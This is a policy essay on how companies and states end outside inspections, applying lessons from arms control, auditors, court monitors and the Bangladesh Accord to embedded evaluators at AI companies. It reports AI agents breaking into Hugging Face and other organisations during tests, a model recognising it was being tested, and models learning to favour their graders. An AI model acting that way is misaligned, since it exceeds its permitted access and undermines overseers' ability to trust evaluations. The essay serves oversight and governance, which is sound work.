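Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wrote in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China. He wants all five long-established nuclear powers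 to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a replacement.

### Force, sanctions and reciprocity

Military threats repeatedly led Iraq to reopen sites to inspectors, but each threat worked only while Iraq believed that cooperation would prevent an attack. Sanctions lasted longer and probably help to explain why Iraq tolerated inspectors for seven years, but they stopped working as an incentive when Iraq came to doubt that compliance would end them. Under New START, reciprocity worked better than threats or sanctions had in Iraq, and cost far less, until one side lost interest in the exchange.

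The ban on stopping inspections helped somewhat in Iraq. U Thant had accepted in 1967 that Egypt was exercising a right, but nobody could seriously argue that Baghdad was. The oil embargo stayed in force unless the Council voted to lift it, so Iraq's friends on the Council couldn't end it by blocking a vote. When Iraq gave way in 2002, the Council could set the inspectors' powers without renegotiating them from scratch. But the ban applied only to Iraq, so it didn't stop the United States and Britain from ending the inspections by going to war.

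New START's rules made it easy to establish that Russia was in breach and gave the United States a lawful way to respond in kind, but they didn't bring back any inspections.

Russia could have withdrawn from New START on three months' notice, but it stayed in the treaty and broke it. That is some evidence against the view that a lawful exit gives governments a reason not to break their word. Withdrawal would also have freed the United States from the treaty's limits, which Russia seems to have wanted to keep. A right to leave the whole treaty is therefore of little use to a government that objects only to the inspections. Negotiators could offer such a government a lawful way to pause inspections, but its partner would then have to accept limits that it could no longer properly check.

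## How companies end the work of auditors, court monitors and factory inspectors

Rules about ending inspections are more likely to work on firms than they were on Iraq or Russia, because courts can enforce them on firms. An American company can dismiss its financial auditor but must do so publicly. A company under a court-ordered monitor has to persuade a judge or a prosecutor to end the monitoring. The clothing brands that paid for factory inspections in Bangladesh after 2013 had signed a five-year contract.

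### Dismissing an auditor in public

Proposals for auditing AI companies often borrow from the rules for financial auditors. A company listed in the United States can dismiss its auditor, but it must hire another because it still has to publish audited accounts every year.

The company must also report the change of auditor under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form on which American companies announce important events. The deadline is four business days, according to *Down for the Account*, a guide by the law firm Sidley. The company must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's reasons for the change, according to guidance from the staff of the market regulator, the SEC (2008). If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that. A letter that isn't ready in time can be filed up to ten business days after the first filing, according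 to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*.

When an auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must disclose any disagreements with the auditor from its last two financial years and the months since, according to SEC staff. The law firm Cooley's guide, *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, says that "disagreement" broadly covers differences over accounting principles, disclosures or the scope of the audit that might have affected the auditor's report.

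A company that ends an auditor's work has a stronger duty to explain why than most arms control treaties impose, because the auditor can publicly contradict the company within about three weeks.

Publicity protects auditors only if investors or lenders react to it. Sidley warns companies that a change of auditor may cause concern in the market and advises them to prepare for questions. Researchers could test this by comparing share prices after dismissals with and without a reported disagreement. But a fall in price might reflect doubts about the accounts more than the dismissal. And companies that feared the worst reaction would have kept their auditors, so they wouldn't appear in the data.

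The bigger weakness is that the company pays the auditor, who may go easy on it to keep the work. In an invented example, a client brings an auditor $1 million in profit a year and would normally stay for eight more years. If challenging the accounts raises the chance of dismissal by 25 percentage points, the challenge costs the auditor an expected $2 million. But staying silent could cost the auditor $50 million in lawsuits and lost business if a fraud came to light.

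- If the chance of that is 5%, silence costs an expected $2.5 million, and the auditor does better to challenge the accounts.
- If it is 3%, silence costs only $1.5 million, and the auditor does better to say nothing.

Disclosure makes dismissal less attractive to the company, but it does not replace the auditor's lost income. It also reveals nothing about an auditor who gave in to the company and kept the job.

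The European Union's *Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) restricts when companies can dismiss auditors. Its *Chapter IX Appointment and Dismissal* requires "proper grounds", which do not include a difference of opinion about accounting or audit procedures. If an auditor leaves during its term, both the auditor and the company must explain why to the public authority that oversees auditors. A later version, reproduced by Better Regulation, extends the protection to disputes over sustainability reporting.

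The European rule protects an auditor during a dispute with a company better than the American rule does. But the company may be able to wait until the auditor's term ends and then choose someone more agreeable, so an auditor who hopes for another term still has a reason to please the company. A single long, non-renewable term would remove that reason, though the audit firm might still hope to sell the company other services.

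### Apple and a monitor it couldn't dismiss

In July 2013 an American judge, Denise Cote, found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Her injunction that September required Apple to improve its antitrust training and policies, and to accept an outside monitor who would review them. The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple nominated the candidates, and Apple could object to them but could not propose its own without the plaintiffs' agreement. In October Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer, for two years.

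*United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), a ruling by the Second Circuit appeals court, describes how Apple and Bromwich soon quarrelled. Bromwich was supposed to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, but he asked to interview directors within six days. He wrote to Apple's chief executive and board, urging them to deal with him without their outside lawyers. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including an administrative fee, and billed more than $138,000 for his first two weeks.

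Apple asked Cote to suspend the injunction during its appeal and to disqualify Bromwich. She refused both requests in January 2014. The following month an appeals panel also declined to suspend the monitoring, but it held the plaintiffs to a narrow reading of Bromwich's job. He could assess whether Apple had suitable compliance programmes and explained them to staff, but not investigate whether staff were breaking antitrust law. He could demand documents and interviews only about the compliance programmes.

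In May 2015, less than five months before the appointment of Apple's antitrust monitor was due to end, the Second Circuit rejected Apple's appeal to have the monitor disqualified. The court did say that some of Apple's allegations "give pause". *Apple fails to disqualify antitrust monitor in e-books case* (Stempel and Raymond, 2015) reported the ruling as the failure of a bid to end the appointment early.

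Apple failed to remove the monitor but obtained limits on what he could do, which is a reasonable result if some of its complaints were justified. The injunction also allowed Apple to raise an objection with the plaintiffs within ten days and take it to Cote if they couldn't agree. Jesse Furman, one of the appeal judges, wrote separately that Apple had largely ignored this process and let its grievances pile up, and that Cote dealt promptly with the complaints Apple did bring her.

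The monitor's pay created the opposite problem from the auditor's. Apple paid Bromwich on terms its opponents had approved, and he earned more if the work grew. The appeals court called this "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". The parties later went to mediation and agreed on a rate of $1,000 an hour. If the judge had approved a fixed budget at the start, Bromwich would have had less reason to expand the job, and Apple less reason to suspect him of doing so.

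### When the prosecutor no longer wants a monitor

Many monitors instead work under settlements between companies and prosecutors. Glencore, a Swiss commodities group, pleaded guilty in 2022 in a bribery and market manipulation case and agreed to pay more than $1 billion. Global Relay's *DOJ ends energy giant Glencore’s monitorship early* reports that the company also accepted two monitors for three years.

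In March 2025 the Justice Department ended its monitoring of Glencore early. Prosecutors said they were using their "sole discretion" under the plea agreement, according to Northey (2025), in *DOJ cuts short oversight of energy behemoth Glencore in bribery case*. A judge granted the request to end the monitoring, according to Prentice and Lynch (2025), in *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say*. Their sources said that the department's new leaders were sceptical of monitors and that companies had been pressing the department to remove them.

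Glencore could not dismiss its monitors, but it could benefit when a new administration lost interest in them. Unlike Iraq's supporters on the Security Council, the prosecutors could end the monitoring without persuading another government. They went to a judge, but the plea agreement already left the decision to them.

The department may have had good reasons to end the monitoring early, rather than doing Glencore a favour. The company said it had made "significant progress" on compliance. It also paid $142 million for the monitors in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*. But monitors' reports are usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Glencore had improved enough.

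In April the department decided to keep the monitors at the Canadian bank TD and the military housing company Balfour Beatty Communities, according to *US to keep monitors in place for TD Bank, Balfour Beatty* (Lynch and Prentice, 2025). In May it confirmed that it was reviewing all existing monitorships, criticised "unrestrained monitors" and set limits on their costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (Compliance Week, 2025) found that some monitorships had ended early and others continued.

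A settlement could make such decisions easier to assess by borrowing from the rules for auditors. If the prosecutor wanted to end the monitoring early, the monitor would file a public letter listing the unfinished tasks, and a judge would have to consider it. The monitoring might still end early, but the public would know what the company had left undone.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The next month clothing brands and trade unions began signing the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). It set up a five-year inspection programme and had no clause letting a brand leave early.

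The brands signed the contract, but the inspectors worked in their suppliers' factories. Each brand promised to make its suppliers admit inspectors and carry out repairs, and to stop buying from any that still refused after warnings. A factory owner could therefore shut the inspectors out, but would then lose every customer that had signed.

At least one factory went to court to get an inspection. Liberty Fashion Wears complained that the Accord had relied on a faulty report from the supermarket Tesco, and in 2016 it won an order for a proper inspection, according to the Supreme Court of Bangladesh's *Writ Petition No. 8716 of 2017* (2018). The following March, the inspectors rated one building and the washing plant unsafe and recommended closing both. The Accord then declined to supervise the repairs because, it said, the factory wasn't on its list, and the company sued again.

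The contract also protected the inspectors from the brands. The chief inspector was appointed by a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. The brands paid into a common fund in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Unlike an auditor, an inspector who annoyed one brand therefore didn't risk losing a client.

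Under the Bangladesh Accord, the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that they brought cases against two brands in 2016. Both brands settled before a hearing and paid more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018), a statement from one of the unions. The settlements are good evidence that the Accord bound the brands, but the cases took about two years, and neither brand is known to have tried to leave.

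### How Bangladesh ended the Accord's local work

The contract did not bind Bangladesh's government or courts, and the Accord needed official permission to keep an office there. In April 2018, shortly before the five years ended, the High Court barred the government from extending the Accord's stay. The Daily Star reported that the petition came from Smart Jeans, a factory that felt the inspectors had wronged it. The government still granted six more months in May, but the court renewed its order. *Bangladesh to eject safety inspectors brought in after Rana Plaza disaster* (Safi, 2018) reported, two days before the deadline, that the Accord faced closing its Dhaka office at the end of November.

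The brands and unions had already signed a new agreement to continue the inspections. The Accord appealed, and in May 2019 it reached a deal with the factory owners' association, the BGMEA. The Supreme Court accepted the deal, which gave the Accord 281 more working days before it handed its work to a new body. Until then, the owners would have their own unit inside the Accord, according to The Daily Star's *Accord can stay for 281 days from May 8*.

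Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020) notes that the government endorsed the agreement. The association's president, Rubana Huq, welcomed a move to "self-monitoring" in an interview with Chowdhury, published in *Bangladesh Court Gives Watchdog another Year Overseeing Safety at Garment Factories* (2019).

The new body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), took over the Accord's staff and operations on 1 June 2020. Its *RSC Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2020) describes a board with six seats each for factory owners, brands and unions. This reduced the unions' share of the votes from half to a third and raised the owners' share from none to a third.

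Inspections continued, though more slowly at first. The table combines figures from the RMG Sustainability Council's *Status Inspections Programme* (2023) with a later total from the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, on the assumption that both count inspections the same way.

| Period | Inspections | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to May 2020, under the Accord | 45,834 | 7,000 |
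| June 2020 to June 2023, under the RSC | 11,219 | 3,600 |
| July 2023 to September 2026, under the RSC | 19,751 | 6,100 |

The pandemic caused part of the drop by stopping visits for about six months in 2020. The Accord had also finished most of the first inspections by then. The later recovery suggests that the handover did not permanently reduce the number of visits.

Huq said in 2019 that factories had completed more than 92% of the repairs. In November 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council reported that 78% of its 1,648 factories had passed 90% of their initial repairs, but also that more than 1,000 were behind schedule. It had yet to verify fire alarms in 1,307 factories and fire suppression systems in 1,098. A factory can therefore complete 90% of its initial repairs and still lack a working alarm. By September 2026 inspectors had recorded 297,126 safety problems, and average progress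 on repairs was 81%. This average isn't comparable with the earlier figures, because inspectors keep adding factories and finding new problems.

The handover seems to have weakened the penalties more than the inspections. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo written with two other labour rights groups, counts the factories the RSC moved to the final stage, when brands must stop buying from them. There were 24 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. The board had meanwhile approved an extra grace period for factories that showed "willingness/cooperativeness". At least 44 of the 57 factories the RSC expelled were still exporting more than 60 days later, 13 of them to brands in the Accord.

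The campaigners want the factory owners off the board, and fewer expulsions could mean that fewer factories were dangerous. But the campaigners also quote the RSC's own board minutes from March 2023, according to which it had become "much easier" for factories to escape the warning process. Safer factories are an even weaker explanation for the exports to Accord brands, since the RSC had not readmitted any of those 13 factories.

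The Accord's fixed term gave factory owners a date on which to challenge it, and the brands' promise to continue was of little use without the host government's permission. Drafters could ask the host government to guarantee inspectors access for the whole term and any renewal. They could also decide in advance who may sit on the board of a successor body, and bar the inspected firms from voting on penalties.

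## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Apple couldn't dismiss its antitrust monitor because a judge had appointed him, and the clothing brands in Bangladesh had signed a contract that unions could enforce. The outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies usually have weaker protection. The company invited them, and the terms made public so far contain no rule on whether it can end their work early.

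Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished AI models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is training a model or using it internally. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the company instead, with the same access as its employees.

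### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for embedded evaluators and said that Anthropic would admit them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators there "employee-like access". Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's promise followed the details of that attack.

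Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. But two people who knew about the talks said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and one of the sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

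Between the pledges and these talks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It is one page long and doesn't specify how the evaluations should work or who may end them.

The pledges and the accord therefore gave evaluators no right to enter a company or stay there. Their access depends on what each evaluator can negotiate.

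### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

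These terms are much better than those METR had accepted at OpenAI in June. When METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the summary.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for a public authority under a statute, so a bank can't make them leave. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and the reported terms don't specify how long the arrangement will last or include a rule on ending it early.

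METR is also the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews one chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Building trust gradually makes sense, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company whose work it is reviewing.

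### OpenAI's pilot and its four agreements

OpenAI had tried an embedded evaluation before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

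OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are research organisations, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model rather than only what it produces. METR's task concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

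| | METR and Redwood (pilot) | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three weeks | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Scope | Monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
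| Staff access | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest others | Not reported | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Not reported |
| Redaction | Sensitive information; evaluators can't independently disclose redactions | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
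| Publication | Broad summary | Two reports | Findings | Findings, except about models used only internally | Findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Early termination | No rule reported | No rule reported | No rule reported | No rule reported | No rule reported |

Apollo has published the most about its terms. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or creates a security risk, or if OpenAI regards it as intellectual property. It has agreed not to hide data just because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the newsletter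 thezvi, which quotes parts of all four agreements.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. If access ended early, Apollo could presumably use that right to tell the public what it hadn't managed to check, but the right doesn't require OpenAI to let Apollo finish.

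The full contracts are private and may well have termination clauses, as most service contracts do. If one doesn't, OpenAI would break it by sending the evaluators home before the agreed date. But American courts usually award money for a broken contract and seldom order two organisations to keep working together, and a nonprofit evaluator would struggle to show a large financial loss. If the evaluators work on OpenAI's devices, the company could also cut off their access within minutes, long before any court heard the case.

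The evaluators would then leave much of their evidence behind, because the Apollo team works on OpenAI's equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, inspectors keep the detailed findings about a suspected violation. An agreement could protect the evidence by requiring OpenAI to preserve everything the evaluators had collected, or by placing a copy with someone both sides trust.

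### How access can end without a termination

Much of this work will end soon anyway, so OpenAI doesn't need a termination clause to stop it. Transluce's six weeks of work will be over before a serious dispute could reach a judge. OpenAI and Transluce "share the intent" to carry out a longer assessment in 2027, but that wording doesn't commit them to it.

A short term also makes delay more valuable to the company. If an argument about access takes three weeks, Transluce loses half its time, while Apollo loses about a sixth. Something like this happened when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. In that case OpenAI extended the access, and the evaluators praised what it eventually gave them.

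Evaluators can also run out of time because the company releases the model. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked, but the institute couldn't verify this. The institute is a government body, but it was in much the same position as a private evaluator because OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily.

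#### Narrow scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI wasn't giving the access it had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. Chen said the evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

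Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) points out that neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell where the limit is. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

An example with invented numbers shows how much scope matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model learned to deceive its developers during training, and that this is equally likely to have happened in any of five stages. If evaluators can examine the stage where it happened, they have an 80% chance of noticing the problem, and they never raise a false alarm.

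- If they can examine all five stages and find nothing, the chance that there is a problem falls from 30% to about 8%.
- If they can examine only one stage and find nothing, the chance falls only to about 26%.

A company that narrows an evaluation hasn't ended it, but has made it much less likely to find the problem. A clean report from the narrow evaluation is therefore almost no evidence that the problem is absent, even though the evaluators are just as competent. The public may not realize the evaluation was narrowed unless the report explains it, so Apollo's right to describe those limits is useful.

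The example assumes that the one stage the evaluators examine is no more dangerous than the others. That may not hold for OpenAI, which chose its largest reinforcement learning run, where problems may be most likely. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can come to favour the preferences of whoever grades them. If half the risk were in that run, a clean report would reduce the chance of a problem from 30% to about 20%.

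#### Approved interviewees

Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell an evaluator what it has missed. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with that employee.

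OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek a formal statement from the company about anything they learn informally. But an employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem is unlikely to want those managers to know about the conversation. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would address this problem.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, has made the restriction look more serious. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for speaking out. The three dispute that account and say they never received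 a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled.

OpenAI may have had good grounds for the firings, since any company would worry about employees who discuss its most valuable secrets in disappearing messages. But Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell outsiders, including approved ones.

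#### Not inviting the evaluators back

The simplest way for a company to get rid of an evaluator is to wait until the work ends and not invite it back. There is no clear public example of a leading AI company doing this in retaliation for a bad report. METR lists seven published reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and systems between October 2025 and November 2026. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than a month after the critical summary of the summer pilot appeared.

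Reuters reports that METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from admitting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgments when they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's changes had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their account is evidence that a party under inspection can soften a report without making a threat.

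Financial auditors are afraid of losing a client's fees, but METR could probably survive without any one AI company, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It couldn't do its work without access, though, and only a few companies build the most advanced models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

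### What the companies fear, and what the critics want

The companies' main worry is that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organisations as well as individuals, METR couldn't work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and losing its only host would harm it much more.

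Even a well-meaning evaluator can suffer a security breach. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a company about to share unreleased models has reason to ask for precautions.

Keeping work on company devices and excluding model designs are reasonable responses to that risk. Protecting trade secrets doesn't seem to require a six-week limit or a ban on disclosing redactions. A company could protect the same secrets for six months, and an evaluator can say that a passage was removed without revealing what it contained.

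Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they had to when Altman had already committed to more.

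Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and the people they interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's account of the approval terms comes partly from the assessors. The thezvi newsletter welcomes the pilots but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. It also describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work for OpenAI.

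OpenAI says there is no standard yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This is a fair defence of starting with pilots, and no law required the company to sign any of the agreements. But OpenAI's explanation is a weaker defence against the charge that Altman promised more. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR proposed, and Transluce has said its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

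OpenAI says the assessments support its obligations under the White House Accord, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge because it sets no minimum level of access.

### Halts that weren't meant to hide anything

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. A week later it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic has since lifted the halt.

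This looks like an honest suspension, because the tests were dangerous, Anthropic halted only one kind of test rather than all outside work, and it disclosed the problem within days. That autumn, METR went on to publish its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Russia's exemption from New START inspections, by contrast, covered every base and lasted until the treaty expired.

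A dishonest company could still stop a test by claiming it was unsafe. Evaluators would be better protected if the company had to let them inspect the test's records during the halt. They could then judge whether the danger was real without running anything dangerous.

Evaluators can withdraw too. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a record of its assessments, notes that Apollo declined in February 2026 to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report on the model explained that in early tests the model's output often indicated that it had recognised it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought it would learn little without many more experiments.

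By declining, Apollo avoided putting its name to a conclusion it couldn't support. Anthropic didn't need Apollo's approval and released the model anyway. By contrast, a company whose financial auditor refuses to sign can't meet its legal duty to publish audited accounts.

The Sri Lankan monitors stayed too long partly because people would have blamed them for ending the ceasefire. Apollo could face a similar choice at OpenAI if its access doesn't improve. If it leaves, there may be nobody outside the company examining the questions it works on, but if it stays, its presence may reassure readers however carefully it describes the limits of its access.

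### Access that the law compels

The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities a right of access that companies can't revoke. This right covers general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the company. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and it sets the period for access.

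If a company refuses access, Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. It might also prefer a fine to revealing a serious problem, but the Commission can also order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

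These powers fix the main weaknesses of the OpenAI agreements. The Commission picks the evaluators and decides how long they need, so the evaluators don't depend on the company for their next job. But the law mainly covers models companies put on the European market. It is less clear that the Commission could send evaluators to examine a model an American company uses only internally, and embedded evaluators are most useful for those models. A Commission evaluation is also more likely to follow a known problem than to find one during training.

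American law is weaker so far. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing new models, but it doesn't require them to let any evaluators in. The act also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to public authorities or their own managers, but not those who confide in a private evaluator such as Apollo.

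California also sued OpenAI in November, the same week as the four agreements. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest the state's requests for evidence, but it can't end them on its own, as it could end a voluntary evaluation. Lawsuits are slow, though, and deal mainly with past events. If the case ends in a settlement or an injunction, the state could ask for an outside monitor like the one a judge imposed on Apple.

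Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. A company covered by the requirement can't choose to stop being audited, which is a large improvement on audits by invitation. But it may still be able to dismiss a particular auditor, as American companies can with their financial auditors. How well the audits work will depend partly on who chooses the auditor, who can replace it and whether the public learns why it was replaced.

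### Proposals for AI auditing

Proposals for AI auditing concentrate on getting evaluators into companies. AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, published the most detailed one, *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January 2026. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the paper has 47 co-authors and sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an audit of limited length to continuous checking meant to withstand deliberate deception.

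A company's right to end an audit matters more at the higher levels. If a company dismisses its auditor near the end of a one-month review, the auditor already has most of what it needs. But continuous checking provides assurance only while it lasts, and a company planning to deceive its auditors would have an obvious reason to interrupt it. The top level therefore needs a rule on dismissal as well as good technical methods.

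Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes that outside assessments of training runs become a standard part of AI safety. A company would then find it harder to end them quietly, because people would notice a missing assessment. This would matter only if customers and investors cared. METR's October proposal covers timely publication and openness about redactions and about limits on access, which would help readers judge a report but wouldn't stop a company from removing the evaluator.

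An open letter that more than 200 researchers signed in September comes closest to addressing the dismissal of evaluators. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. That protection could apply when a company ends an evaluation because it dislikes the results. Proving the motive would be difficult, since the company could cite cost, security or a change of priorities.

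The American rule for financial auditors avoids that difficulty because it requires companies to disclose every dismissal, whatever the motive, and gives the auditor a chance to reply. An AI company could promise the same in its contracts today. Its announcement of a dismissal could list the questions the evaluators had not finished and the access requests the company had refused.

To be useful here, the rule would need to cover not only formal dismissals but also terms that end without renewal and cases where the company withdraws access that the evaluator still needs. This could produce many harmless announcements. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies during a fixed one-month window, so each evaluation ended on schedule. An evaluator in that position could confirm in one sentence that it had completed its work.

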